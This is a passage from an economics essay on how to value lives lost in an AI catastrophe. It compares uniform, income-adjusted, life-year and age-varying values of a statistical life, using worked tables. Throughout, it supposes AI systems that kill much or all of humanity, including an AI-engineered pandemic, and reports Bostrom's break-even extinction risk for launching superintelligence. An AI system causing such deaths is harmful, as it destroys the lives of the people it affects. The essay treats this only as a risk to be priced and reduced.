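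The simplest way to extend equal treatment is to apply one figure to everyone on Earth. *The Black Hole Case* did this with a value of $5 million per life. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts*, gives a more recent example. It uses forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which more than 200 people, including experts and forecasters with strong records, estimated the chances of catastrophes. The forecasters with strong records gave a 0.73 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. With a VSL of $7 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, reducing that chance by a hundredth, to about 0.723 percent, would be worth $8.4 billion for American deaths alone and $217 billion for deaths worldwide.

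The author had not checked the workings and describes the result as a personal view, but it makes sense that the global value is about 26 times the American one, because Americans are about one in 26 of the people at risk in that calculation. The author also raises a harder problem. The American total is what a risk reduction is worth to the US government, but nobody in particular holds the global value, which is what the reduction would be worth to a hypothetical actor who values every life as the US government values American ones.

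A real actor who valued all lives equally would probably be a charity or an international fund, with other ways to save lives. A commenter on the post compares the $7 million with roughly $5,000, the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. At $5,000 each, the 8.2 million expected deaths avoided in the running example would justify spending $41 billion, compared with $116 trillion at DOT's value. No charity could save 8.2 million more lives at the present price, so $41 billion is too strict a limit. Still, a donor with a fixed budget should compare an action with the best alternative use of the money, and the action can be worth far less to that donor than $14.2 million per expected death avoided because other lives can be saved for less.

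### How equity weights produce equal values

Equity weights show what an equal value assumes. Start with the formula for transferring the US VSL, and multiply it by a weight that is larger for poorer countries:

weighted value = US VSL × (country income ÷ US income)^elasticity × (reference income ÷ country income)^exponent

The reference income is the income at which a dollar has a weight of 1. The exponent determines how much more a dollar counts for a poorer person. For someone with a tenth of the reference income, a dollar counts ten times as much if the exponent is 1 and a hundred times as much if it is 2.

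If the exponent equals the elasticity, country income cancels out:

weighted value = US VSL × (reference income ÷ US income)^elasticity

When every life is given the same value, that value depends on the reference income. With US income as the reference, it is $14.2 million. With a reference income of 28 percent of the US level, close to the world average at PPP, it is about $4.0 million at an elasticity of 1.0 and $2.1 million at 1.5. The total for the running example falls from $116 trillion to $33 trillion or $17 trillion, respectively. All three totals value lives equally, so equal valuation alone does not justify using $14.2 million.

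Farrow works this algebra backwards for the United States. A single VSL combined with an elasticity of about 0.5 implies an exponent of 0.5. On older income data, a dollar would then have a weight of 2.1 for the poorest fifth of households, 1 for the middle fifth and 0.5 for the richest fifth. He suggests that analysts could apply these weights to all benefits and costs, probably as a test alongside the standard analysis. But agencies may use one VSL simply because the alternative would be politically impossible. In that case, we could infer little from their choice about how they think a dollar of compliance costs should count for a poor household.

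Equity weights with other exponents make the values unequal again. In a country with a tenth of US income, an elasticity of 1.0 gives an unweighted VSL of $1.42 million. With US income as the reference, an exponent of 0.5 raises this to $4.5 million, an exponent of 1.0 to $14.2 million (the US value) and an exponent of 1.5 to $44.9 million. At $44.9 million, a life in the poor country counts for more than three times an American one. Hardly anyone who uses equity weights intends this, but an analyst can produce such a result by accident by changing the elasticity without changing the exponent.

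Weights based purely on wellbeing would not give exactly equal values either. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, would weight each dollar by the utility it adds. Multiplying the VSL by that weight gives the utility of being alive, which in the standard model is higher for people who consume more. The values are therefore equal only if everyone's life contains the same amount of wellbeing. Someone who wants every life to count equally despite differences in wellbeing is relying on a separate moral principle and should state it.

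Costs need the same weights as benefits. Suppose the action in the running example costs $10 trillion, the elasticity and the exponent are both 1, and US income is the reference. The weighted benefit is then $116 trillion, but the weighted cost depends on who pays. The table uses a simplified world of four income groups, described below.

| Who pays the $10 trillion | Weighted cost | Weighted benefit ÷ weighted cost |
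|---|---|---|
| People with US incomes | $10 trillion | 11.6 |
| Everyone, in proportion to income | $36 trillion | 3.3 |
| Everyone, the same amount each | $80 trillion | 1.5 |

If everyone pays in proportion to income, the benefit is 3.3 times the cost with or without weighting; the unweighted benefit is $33 trillion. If everyone pays the same amount, each person pays about $1,220. For people with 3 percent of US income, that is almost half a year's income, and weighting counts it as a greater loss than the same payment from richer people.

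Changing the reference income multiplies the weighted benefit and the weighted cost by the same number, so the ratios in the table stay the same. The ratios do change if the analyst weights only the benefit. Analysts often do this by comparing a global benefit at the full US value with an unweighted cost. The comparison is fair if Americans, or others with similar incomes, pay the whole cost. Otherwise it overstates the benefit relative to the cost, by a factor of 3.6 when everyone pays in proportion to income.

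### The running example worldwide

The uniform total is simple multiplication:

8.2 million × $14.2 million ≈ $116 trillion

That is more than a year of world output, which was about $110 trillion in 2024 at market exchange rates. Spread over the decade, it comes to $1,420 a year for every person alive, including those who earn little more than that, so it can't be an estimate of what humanity would pay.

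A full income-adjusted total needs a VSL for each country, but a simplified world of four income groups gives a good idea of its size. The groups below use assumed round numbers, chosen to resemble the real distribution of income between countries at PPP. They imply world output of about $198 trillion, close to the actual 2024 figure.

| Share of world population | Income relative to the US | Expected deaths avoided | Value at elasticity 1.0 | Value at elasticity 1.5 |
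|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 1.64 million | $16.3 trillion | $13.6 trillion |
| 30% | 30% | 2.46 million | $10.5 trillion | $5.7 trillion |
| 40% | 12% | 3.28 million | $5.6 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| 10% | 3% | 0.82 million | $0.3 trillion | $0.1 trillion |
| 100% | 28% on average | 8.2 million | about $33 trillion | about $21 trillion |

The richest fifth of people account for half of the total with an elasticity of 1.0 and almost two-thirds with an elasticity of 1.5. The poorest tenth hardly affect either total. The floor of 20 times annual income would not change the results, because even the poorest group's VSL at an elasticity of 1.5 ($74,000) is above its floor of $52,000.

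At 1.0, every country's VSL is 165 times income, so a 0.1-point reduction in everyone's risk is worth 0.165 years of world output. Multiplying that by $198 trillion gives the same $33 trillion total. At 1.5, calculating each country separately would give a slightly higher figure than the table, because incomes also vary within each group.

These sums are in international dollars. At market exchange rates, the total at an elasticity of 1.0 is 0.165 × $110 trillion, or about $18 trillion in US dollars. The gap between $33 trillion and $18 trillion comes from the currency conversion, not from ethics or evidence about risk, but it is large enough to reverse a decision about an action that costs $25 trillion.

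The right total depends on who is deciding and who will pay. A US agency under current guidance should lead with $4.8 trillion. Governments negotiating how to share a cost need the income-adjusted sum, because it comes closest to what their populations would agree to pay. A body that treats everyone's life as equally important can use a uniform value, provided it states the reference income and weights the costs.

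### When unequal values change the ranking

In an extinction scenario, an action's global benefit is the fall in the probability of extinction multiplied by the total value of everyone's lives. That total is the same for every action, so changing the elasticity or the weights multiplies all the benefits by the same number. If one action lowers the probability by 0.2 percentage points and another lowers it by 0.1, the first is worth twice as much whether each 0.1-point reduction is valued at $116 trillion, $33 trillion or $4.8 trillion. These changes also leave the ranking by benefit per dollar of cost the same, as long as the analyst does not also change how the costs are counted.

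The total still matters for deciding whether to act at all. If an action lowers the probability by 0.1 percentage points and costs 50 trillion international dollars, shared in proportion to income, it fails under both the income-adjusted sum and properly weighted equal values. It passes only if the analyst compares the unweighted cost of $50 trillion with the uniform-value benefit of $116 trillion, which is the mismatch between benefits and costs described above.

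Who dies in a partial catastrophe depends on how it unfolds, so the ranking of actions can depend on how lives in different countries are valued. Suppose two actions cost the same, and each lowers the probability of a different AI-engineered pandemic by 0.1 percentage points. One pandemic would kill 500 million people in the richest group in the table, and the other would kill 2 billion people in the group whose income is 12 percent of the US level.

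| How the analyst values lives | Preventing 500,000 expected deaths in the richest group | Preventing 2 million expected deaths in the 12 percent group |
|---|---|---|
| Equal values of $14.2 million | $7.1 trillion | $28.4 trillion |
| Income-adjusted, elasticity 1.0 | $5.0 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Income-adjusted, elasticity 1.5 | $4.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

With equal values, the action that prevents four times as many deaths is worth more, but adjusting for income reverses the ranking. At an elasticity of 1.0, the pandemic in the poorer group would have to kill 5.8 times as many people before preventing it was worth more, and at 1.5, 14 times as many. An American agency that counts only its own residents would give no value to preventing the pandemic in the poorer group.

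The same conflict can arise in an extinction scenario when choosing between actions, because some would help only part of the population survive the catastrophe rather than prevent it. With an elasticity of 1.0, a shelter programme that saved 100 million people in the richest group would be valued the same as one that saved about 580 million people in the 12 percent group.

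## Valuing lives or life-years

All the totals so far give a child's death the same value as the death of an 80-year-old in the same country. Some economists prefer to count the years of life lost in each death. To put a money value on each expected year, they use the value of a statistical life-year (VSLY), which they usually derive by dividing a VSL by remaining life expectancy. If everyone dies at once, switching from lives to life-years changes the total by only about a tenth. The change can be much larger if the catastrophe is years away, or if AI would otherwise have made lives longer.

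### From a VSL to a value per year

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that a VSL of $10 million belongs to a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. DOT's figure gives:

$14.2 million ÷ 40 = $355,000

That is about six times what the average American consumes in a year, the same multiple that Jones found using older figures for both.

This division treats a year of life in the 2060s as worth the same as one now. If the analyst discounts later years at 3 percent, a year of life 30 years away counts for only 41 percent as much as one today, and the 40 years together are worth 23.1 present years:

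(1 − 1.03^−40) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 23.1

Dividing the $14.2 million VSL by 23.1 discounted life-years gives a value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) of about $614,000. At a 7 percent discount rate, the VSLY would be $1.07 million, because the same VSL is divided by fewer discounted life-years.

An analyst therefore has to apply a VSLY with the same discount rate used to derive it. Multiplying $614,000 by 40 undiscounted years values the 40-year-old's life at $24.6 million, 73 percent too much. Multiplying $355,000 by 23.1 discounted years gives $8.2 million, 42 percent too little. The mistake is easy to make when one person derives the VSLY and another uses it, so anyone who publishes a VSLY should state its discount rate.

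### Lives or years

The argument for valuing life-years is that a person who dies at 20 loses far more life than one who dies at 80. If an action could save only one of two equally large groups, many people would want to know that one group has an average of 60 years left and the other has nine.

The argument against a constant VSLY is that it makes willingness to pay proportional to remaining years, and people don't seem to behave that way, partly because those with fewer years left can spend their savings faster. Each extra year may also add less value than the one before. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which discusses when people should want AI far more capable than humans, allows for this. It uses a typical curvature from health economics, 0.26, which in the simplest version of the model makes the value of a remaining life proportional to its length raised to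 the power 0.74.

The table shows what these assumptions imply if a life with 40 years left is worth $14.2 million.

| Years left | Same VSL for everyone | Constant VSLY, no discounting | Constant VSLY, 3 percent | Each year adds less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $14.2 million | $21.3 million | $17.0 million | $19.2 million |
| 40 | $14.2 million | $14.2 million | $14.2 million | $14.2 million |
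| 9 | $14.2 million | $3.2 million | $4.8 million | $4.7 million |

Discounting and diminishing value both narrow the gap between the young and the old, but neither comes close to closing it.

In its 2003 circular, which has applied again since January 2025, OMB tells federal agencies to consider reporting estimates based on life-years alongside those based on lives. It adds that a rule that saves more life-years is not necessarily better, and that agencies should use a larger VSLY for older people. A subsection of the circular covers the advantages and drawbacks of health measures that weight each year of life by its quality. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB cut this subsection from the final 2023 version, so reinstating the 2003 circular restored it.

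### How many life-years an extinction would cost

The correct method multiplies the number of people at each age by their remaining life expectancy from a life table, then adds up the results. Shulman and Thornley did this for the United States, using a projected population for 2033 and life expectancies from the Social Security Administration. They found that Americans would lose 14.6 billion life-years if a catastrophe killed everyone that year.

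That is about 44 years each for the 330 million Americans they assume elsewhere, or 43 for the 340 million in the running example. They may have projected a larger population for 2033, which would lower the average slightly more. Lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 14.6 million expected life-years, worth $5.2 trillion at $355,000 each, compared with $4.8 trillion by VSL. The life-year total is higher because the average American has slightly more than 40 years left. With a 3 percent discount rate, it would be at most $5.0 trillion, since discounting most reduces the value of young people's long remaining lives.

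The table below uses assumed round numbers for six age groups in the world population, chosen to fit a median age a little over 30 and a life expectancy at birth of about 73, the United Nations figures that Bostrom cites. The last column shows the result of subtracting each group's average age from 73 instead of using a life table.

| Age group | Share of world population | Average age | Years left, as in a life table | 73 minus average age |
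|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 25% | 7 | 68 | 66 |
| 15–29 | 23% | 22 | 54 | 51 |
| 30–44 | 21% | 37 | 40 | 36 |
| 45–59 | 17% | 52 | 27 | 21 |
| 60–74 | 10% | 67 | 16 | 6 |
| 75 and over | 4% | 81 | 8 | −8 |
| Everyone | 100% | 33 | 44 | 40 |

If 8.2 billion people each lost an average of 44 years, they would lose about 360 billion life-years in total. The action in the running example would save 360 million of these in expectation. They are worth $128 trillion at the American VSLY, compared with $116 trillion at the American VSL, when American rates are applied to people in every country. A final estimate should use the UN's tables for each country and each year of age, but doing so is unlikely to change the average by more than a few years.

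Subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth underestimates the years they have left, because life expectancy at birth includes people who die young. People who have reached 67 have already survived those earlier years and can expect to live well past 73. For people over 75, the subtraction even gives a negative number of remaining years.

Lewis (2018) takes this shortcut in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He subtracts a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5 to get 32.5 remaining years per person, or 247 billion life-years for the 7.6 billion people then alive. He calls the method very naive. The subtraction accounts for nearly five of the 12 years between his answer and 44. Most of the rest comes from the lower life expectancy he uses and from his mean age, which is hard to reconcile with a median of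 a little over 30. Bostrom takes a similar shortcut but subtracts the median age, which is lower than the mean. This offsets part of the error, and he gets about 40 years.

Americans and people worldwide have a similar average number of years left to live, because the world's population is younger but people die at younger ages. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and that the gap is considerably narrower for the years that living people have left. He thinks people in rich countries still have more years left, but the figures here are too rough to test that.

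For an extinction, the VSL is the simpler choice for the main estimate, with life-years as a check. Life-years matter more in a partial catastrophe. On the table's figures, a virus that killed only people over 60 would take about 14 years of life from each victim, so a constant VSLY would value each expected death at $4.9 million. If the virus killed only children under 15, each would lose 68 years, and the value would be $24 million.

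### Why health-care thresholds are lower

Health economists usually count quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by the person's health that year. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with a serious illness might count as 0.7. Analysts often judge a treatment by whether it costs less than some threshold per QALY. The best-known American threshold is $50,000, and the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has recommended £20,000 to £30,000.

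These are far below $355,000, partly because they measure something else. A VSLY is an estimate of what people would pay for a year of life, while a health service with a fixed budget needs to know what it would give up by funding a new treatment. If it could gain a QALY elsewhere for £20,000 but spent £60,000 to gain one, other patients would lose three QALYs, however much the public would be willing to pay. The threshold should therefore be close to the cost per QALY of the next-best care, and it will be lower than the VSLY whenever the budget is smaller than people would choose.

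Shulman and Thornley say that the American figure of $50,000 per year of life has no particular normative significance, and that nobody has updated it for inflation or income growth since it became prominent in the mid-1990s. Those updates alone would raise it above $100,000. They think the British range has similar defects, and they cite more principled estimates that put a higher value on a year of life.

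At $100,000 per QALY, they value a 0.1-point reduction in the probability of a global catastrophe at $412 billion, compared with $646 billion using the VSL. The gap is small because they use a VSL of only $7 million, or about $157,000 per life-year. With DOT's central value for 2021, the VSL-based benefit would be $1.09 trillion, or 2.6 times the QALY figure.

The $412 billion is also too high by the usual standards of health economics. Shulman and Thornley discount the ten-year wait at 7 percent but count every later year of life in full, whereas health economists normally discount those years too. Discounting everything at 3 percent gives at most about $340 billion, and at 7 percent at most about $135 billion. Since their programme would cost $320 billion to $400 billion, it would roughly break even at best. The VSL calculation avoids this problem because a VSL already covers a person's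 remaining life. At the old $50,000 threshold, the programme as a whole would cost more than its $206 billion benefit even by their own method, although they believe that many of its parts would still pass a cost-benefit test.

They also count each life-year as a full QALY. Allowing for ill health would lower the benefit, but probably not by much. Lewis points out that halving the benefit would imply that the average survivor's health was about as bad as having major depression or blindness. The weights for old and sick people may also be higher than outsiders assume. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. That implies a weight of at least 0.92 for those patients. The people who would have made decisions for the patients consistently underestimated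 how reluctant the patients were to give up time.

The right figure depends on where the money comes from. If a health ministry would fund AI safety by cutting treatments, a cost-effectiveness threshold is the right test, because it reflects what patients would lose. If a government would raise taxes or borrow, taxpayers would give up ordinary consumption, and the value of a statistical life-year (VSLY) better measures whether they would consider the spending worthwhile.

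Some estimates are low enough to pass either test. Lewis assumes that humanity faces a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century and that spending $1 billion a year would reduce this risk by a hundredth. His average cost is $9,200 per life-year, or about $6,800 if each person counts for 44 years instead of 32.5. His assumption about how much $1 billion a year reduces the risk matters far more than the choice between $100,000 and $355,000, and has much less evidence behind it.

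### When the catastrophe comes later

A person who is 40 today has about 40 years left to live, but in ten years will have only about 30. In his model of how much to spend on AI safety, Jones therefore cuts the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million for a catastrophe ten years away. The same 25 percent cut would reduce DOT's value from $14.2 million to $10.65 million and the US total in the running example from $4.8 trillion to $3.6 trillion. With a 3 percent discount rate, the cut would be 15 percent, because the ten lost years are the last years of life, which are discounted the most.

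Jones's cut leaves 75 percent of the value, close to the 80 percent of life-years that Shulman and Thornley assign to Americans already alive in 2025. In the running example, the share is 77 percent, because Americans alive now have about 43 years left each and will live nearly ten of them during the decade, leaving 33.

A population ages much more slowly than the individuals in it. As today's 40-year-olds get ten years older, children are born with more than 70 years ahead of them, so the average American in 2035 should have about as many years left as the average American now. Jones's cut is therefore right only for an analyst who counts just the people alive today, rather than everyone alive when the catastrophe strikes. It suits his purpose because he models a self-interested person. The running example assumes a constant population, so it needs no cut.

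An analyst who counts only people alive today but values lives instead of life-years should make a smaller deduction. Leaving out the 6.5 percent who will die of other causes before the catastrophe lowers the US total to $4.5 trillion. Taking off another 25 percent for age would amount to valuing life-years. All of these deductions assume that the catastrophe comes at the end of the decade. If it is equally likely in any year of the decade, the average wait is five years and the deductions roughly halve.

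Lewis points out that if only people alive now count, the same reduction in a risk becomes less valuable the longer humanity waits to make it, because fewer of those people are still alive. On this view, someone who planted a bomb with a 1,000-year timer would do no harm. Lewis also describes an alternative that counts whoever is alive when the bomb goes off, but not the descendants they would have had.

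At the other extreme, *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) counts the life-years of all future generations over a timescale of a million years, with no discounting in its main case. It justifies this partly on the grounds that everyone counts equally regardless of age, but counting life-years gives a newborn's death several times the weight of an 80-year-old's. Its totals belong to a separate debate about how much the existence of future people matters.

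### If AI makes lives longer

Life tables assume roughly today's death rates. An AI powerful enough to kill everyone might, if it turned out well, cure most diseases and slow ageing. People killed in a catastrophe would then lose more than 44 years of life on average.

Bostrom supposes that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's annual risk of dying at about 0.07 percent, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). How much such a life is worth depends almost entirely on how the analyst values distant years.

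| How the analyst counts future years | Value with 40 years left | Value with 1,400 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Every year equal, no discounting | $14.2 million | $497 million |
| Each year adds less than the last | $14.2 million | $197 million |
| 3 percent discounting | $14.2 million | about $20 million |

At a 3 percent discount rate, even an endless life has a present value of 33.3 life-years, so its value cannot exceed $20.5 million. Without discounting there is no limit, and a small chance of very long lives can dominate the result. A 1 percent chance of living 1,400 years adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy, almost a third of the present 44.

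The $497 million figure also fails the earlier test for large payments. It implies that each American would pay almost $50,000 a year for ten years, or 89 percent of average consumption, to reduce their risk by 0.1 percentage points. The VSL was estimated from the wages of workers with ordinary life expectancies, and no study has measured what people would pay to live a 300th year. The main estimate should therefore use current life tables, and any allowance for longer lives should appear on a separate line with its discount rate.

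The prospect of longer lives also makes developing AI more attractive despite the risk of extinction. Jones calculates the largest one-time extinction risk worth accepting for an AI that raises economic growth from 2 percent to 10 percent a year. With a relative risk aversion of 2, that risk is 4.9 percent. If the AI also halves death rates, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, it rises to 29.0 percent. The extra years of life can be weighed directly against the years that extinction would take, whereas faster growth mostly gives people more of what they already have plenty of.

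Jones's assumption that AI would lengthen lives also strengthens the case for spending on safety. In his model, the longer lives make a future with AI about 34 percent more valuable, so removing a percentage point of extinction risk from that future is worth 34 percent more. A society could reasonably accept a larger risk to get such an AI and also pay more to make it safer.

Bostrom's simplest comparison gives a more extreme answer. If people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent:

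(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

If AI raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. Both figures treat a small chance of a very long life as a fair exchange for a near-certain ordinary one, and Bostrom acknowledges that few people would bet their remaining years on a coin flip to double them. Elsewhere he assumes that extra years of life have diminishing value, but at the rate he uses, the 97 percent falls only to about 93 percent, which reflects little of this caution. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis considers only people alive today and does not by itself imply any particular policy.

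Bostrom's more detailed models estimate how long to delay AI while researchers make it safer. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. But the models assume that 2.5 percent of people die each year until AI arrives, a constant rate based on a life expectancy of 40 years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to only about 0.76 percent of the world's population a year. Most people have decades before their risk of death gets high, so roughly a third as many people would die during a short delay as the models assume.

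An analyst should consider how an action prevents the catastrophe. If it makes AI safer without slowing it down, longer lives can only add to its benefit. If it works by delaying AI, the analyst should subtract the deaths that AI would have prevented in the meantime. In the running example, lowering the extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points avoids 8.2 million expected deaths, which equals 48 days of deaths from all causes at the present rate. If AI were certain to end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by more than 48 days would therefore lose more lives than the action saved. If there were only a 10 percent chance of AI doing that, the limit would be about 16 months.

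## Adjusting for age when everyone is exposed

An analyst can assume different patterns for how the VSL varies with age. A uniform VSL, which US agencies normally use, is the same at every age. A constant value per life-year makes the VSL proportional to the years a person has left, so it declines from birth and a child's death counts for more than a grandparent's. A rise-and-fall pattern starts low in early adulthood, peaks in middle age and then declines. When a disaster kills mostly old people, the average value per death ranges from about $6 million to $14.2 million, depending on the pattern. When everyone dies, these averages differ less, and most of the remaining difference comes from how each pattern values children.

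### What wages show about working ages

The main evidence that the VSL rises and then falls with age comes from Aldy and Viscusi's *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects*, which studied American workers aged 18 to 62 from 1993 to 2000. Older workers are more likely to die on the job in almost every industry, so Aldy and Viscusi calculated a separate fatality rate for each age group in each industry. The VSL in 2000, in 2000 dollars, was $3.7 million at ages 18–24, $9.4 million at 25–34, $9.7 million at 35–44, $8.1 million at 45–54 and $3.4 million at 55–62. The differences among the three middle groups were not statistically significant, but the values for the youngest and oldest groups were clearly lower.

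Comparing people of different ages in one year mixes the effect of age with the effect of generation. Someone who was 25 in 2000 could expect higher lifetime earnings than someone who was 60, and higher earnings raise the VSL. To separate the two effects, Aldy and Viscusi estimated a VSL for each year of age in each of the eight years, then adjusted for year of birth.

| VSL in 2000 dollars | Age 18 | Peak | Age 62 |
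|---|---|---|---|
| Not adjusted for year of birth | $4.87 million | $8.27 million at age 39 | $1.67 million |
| Adjusted for year of birth | $3.39 million | $7.79 million at age 46 | $5.09 million |

The unadjusted curve is closer to what people alive at the same time would pay. The adjusted curve removes income differences between generations, so it suits an analyst who, like the agencies, ignores income differences among Americans.

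In a companion paper, *Age Differences in the Value of Statistical Life*, Aldy and Viscusi link the shape to what people can afford. Young adults earn little and cannot easily borrow against their future pay, so they have less to spend on safety. Their consumption grows until around 40, and their VSL grows with it. After that, having fewer years left to live matters more.

These results count against a constant VSLY. On the adjusted curve, a year of life is worth about $350,000 to a 62-year-old, more than to any worker under 40. But the estimates are unstable. The VSL for workers aged 45–54 was $1.8 million in the 1993 data and $8.7 million in the 1999 data, far too large a change to reflect a shift in people's preferences. The study also has no data on people younger than 18 or older than 62, who make up about four in ten Americans.

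### Older people and children

*Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?* (Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren, 2020) reviews conflicting evidence on the VSL of older people. Studies of workers over 50 and their spouses find a VSL that stays constant or rises with age. One simulation based on survey answers finds that it rises and then falls. Other surveys find either no significant relationship or a decline of varying size. An analyst who lowers the VSL for an 80-year-old is therefore relying mostly on the intuition that fewer years are worth less.

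Researchers estimate the value for children by asking parents how much they would pay to reduce a risk to their child and how much to reduce a risk to themselves. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) lists five such studies in support of a higher value for children. The child's value was between 1.2 and 2.9 times the adult's, with a midpoint of about 2. All but the lowest ratio were statistically different from 1.

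Only two of the five studies passed a test of whether parents would pay proportionally more for a larger reduction in risk. CPSC replies that this fault need not distort the ratio, which is reasonable because it could affect the child's and the parent's values equally. A more serious problem is that the ratio compares what somebody else would pay for a child's safety with what adults would pay for their own. If parents' concern for their children belongs in the calculation, so might people's concern for their spouses and elderly parents, which the adult VSL leaves out.

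The life-year pattern also values children more than adults, but by a smaller margin. In CPSC's figures, an infant has 78.7 years left and a 48-year-old, the average American adult, has 33.5. At a 2 percent discount rate, the infant's remaining life is worth 1.6 times as much as the adult's.

### Two disputes over age

In 2000, Canada used a VSL 25 percent lower for people over 65, and in 2001 the European Commission recommended a VSL that declines with age. In 2002, EPA analyzed Clear Skies, a proposal to cut air pollution. One of its alternative estimates used a VSL 37 percent lower for people aged 70 and over, and another used a constant VSLY.

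The choice mattered because most of the people the policy would save were old. According to Aldy and Viscusi, EPA expected the policy to prevent about 7,900 deaths a year by 2010, including 6,000 among people aged 65 and over. The estimated benefit of preventing these deaths was $49.8 billion with a uniform VSL, $35.8 billion with the lower value for older people, and $27.4 billion with a constant VSLY. Critics called the adjustment the "senior death discount", and EPA dropped it in May 2003.

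Aldy and Viscusi guessed that few people would have objected if EPA had instead placed a premium on children's lives. CPSC adopted such a premium in April 2024. It followed HHS in setting the adult VSL at $13.0 million in 2023 dollars, and doubled it to $26.0 million for anyone under 18. Many of the deaths that CPSC's rules prevent are among children, so the doubling could greatly raise a rule's estimated benefits. The commissioners approved the guidance by three votes to two (CPSC 2024), and Viscusi was among the economists who opposed it.

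The Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and returned to a single VSL for all ages. In its Federal Register notice (2026-03655), the Commission explains that other agencies use a uniform VSL and that it now considers itself subject to White House guidance, from which it had claimed independence in 2024. It also objects that the doubled value falls by half on a person's 18th birthday, while infants and 17-year-olds get the same value. It argues that the method could fail in court and made the agency appear to be inflating benefits.

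The Commission's best argument is that the evidence is limited. The studies drew on only four surveys, including samples of parents in Milan and Orlando. They covered deaths from illnesses such as cancer, not accidents with consumer products. Lisa Robinson, who co-wrote the review behind the guidance, had also told the Commission that the ratio was too uncertain for its main estimates. She suggested using it at least in a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result depends on an assumption.

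The other arguments are weaker. A sudden drop at 18 is a good reason to use a gradual adjustment, but it doesn't show that a uniform VSL is right. To illustrate the legal risk, the Commission cites a 2023 case about a rule on window coverings, in which the court criticised the Commission's arithmetic. That rule's main estimate used a uniform VSL, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a higher value for children. The Commission also misdescribes the 2024 guidance twice. It calls the doubling part of a sensitivity analysis, although the guidance used it in main estimates, and it complains that the guidance never defined a child, although the guidance set the limit at 18.

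The withdrawal does not show that children and adults have the same VSL. For an AI catastrophe, an analyst can use a uniform VSL in the main estimate and test the result with the doubled value.

### Everyone dies, compared with Covid-19

Robinson and colleagues provide the figures needed to compare extinction with Covid-19, which mostly killed old people. For 11 age groups, they list the 2019 US population, the Covid-19 deaths from February to May 2020, and a VSL under each of the three patterns. The table combines their groups into five and scales up the values to match DOT's VSL of $14.2 million instead of HHS's $10.63 million. The life-year pattern uses a discount rate of 3 percent. The rise-and-fall pattern uses Aldy and Viscusi's adjusted curve, with flat values at the ages Aldy and Viscusi did not study.

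| Age | Share of Americans | Share of Covid-19 deaths | Uniform VSL | Life-year pattern | Rise-and-fall pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 18% | 0.02% | $14.2 million | $18.0 million | $7.2 million |
| 15–34 | 27% | 0.8% | $14.2 million | $16.3 million | $9.3 million |
| 35–54 | 25% | 6.5% | $14.2 million | $13.2 million | $14.3 million |
| 55–74 | 23% | 33% | $14.2 million | $9.0 million | $10.9 million |
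| 75 and over | 7% | 60% | $14.2 million | $4.3 million | $10.9 million |

The average value of a death is the sum of each group's VSL multiplied by its share of the deaths. In an extinction, a group's share of the deaths equals its share of the population. The averages in the next table are calculated from all 11 groups because Covid-19 victims were concentrated at the older end of each band. The table also includes a test that doubles the uniform VSL for everyone under 18, about 22 percent of Americans.

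| Pattern | Average value if everyone dies | US total in the running example | Average value with Covid-19's age distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform VSL | $14.2 million | $4.8 trillion | $14.2 million |
| Life-year pattern, 3 percent discounting | $13.4 million | $4.5 trillion | $6.0 million |
| Rise and fall, $14.2 million at age 40 | $10.6 million | $3.6 trillion | $11.1 million |
| Rise and fall, $14.2 million for the average worker | $12.7 million | $4.3 trillion | $13.3 million |
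| Uniform VSL, doubled for children | $17.4 million | $5.9 trillion | $14.2 million |

The highest average is 2.4 times the lowest for Covid-19, but only 1.6 times for extinction, or 1.3 times without the doubling for children.

The uniform and life-year results are close for an extinction because the average American in this population has about 42 years left to live, and the typical 40-year-old worker used to set the base value has about 41. Shulman and Thornley's projection for 2033 gave a slightly higher average, about 43. Without discounting, the life-year total would be about 3 percent above the uniform one instead of 6 percent below it. Covid-19 victims had far fewer years left, so the life-year pattern cuts the average value per death by 58 percent.

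That cut can reverse a decision. Robinson and colleagues apply the patterns to a study that estimated social distancing would save 1.24 million American lives at a cost of $7.2 trillion. The benefit is $13.2 trillion with a uniform VSL and $10.3 trillion with the rise-and-fall pattern, but only $5.5 trillion with the life-year pattern, which is less than the cost.

If VSL rises and then falls with age, the average VSL is similar for Covid-19 and for an extinction. With Covid-19, the average falls below $14.2 million because people over 55 have a lower VSL than people in middle age. In an extinction, most of the reduction comes instead from children and young adults.

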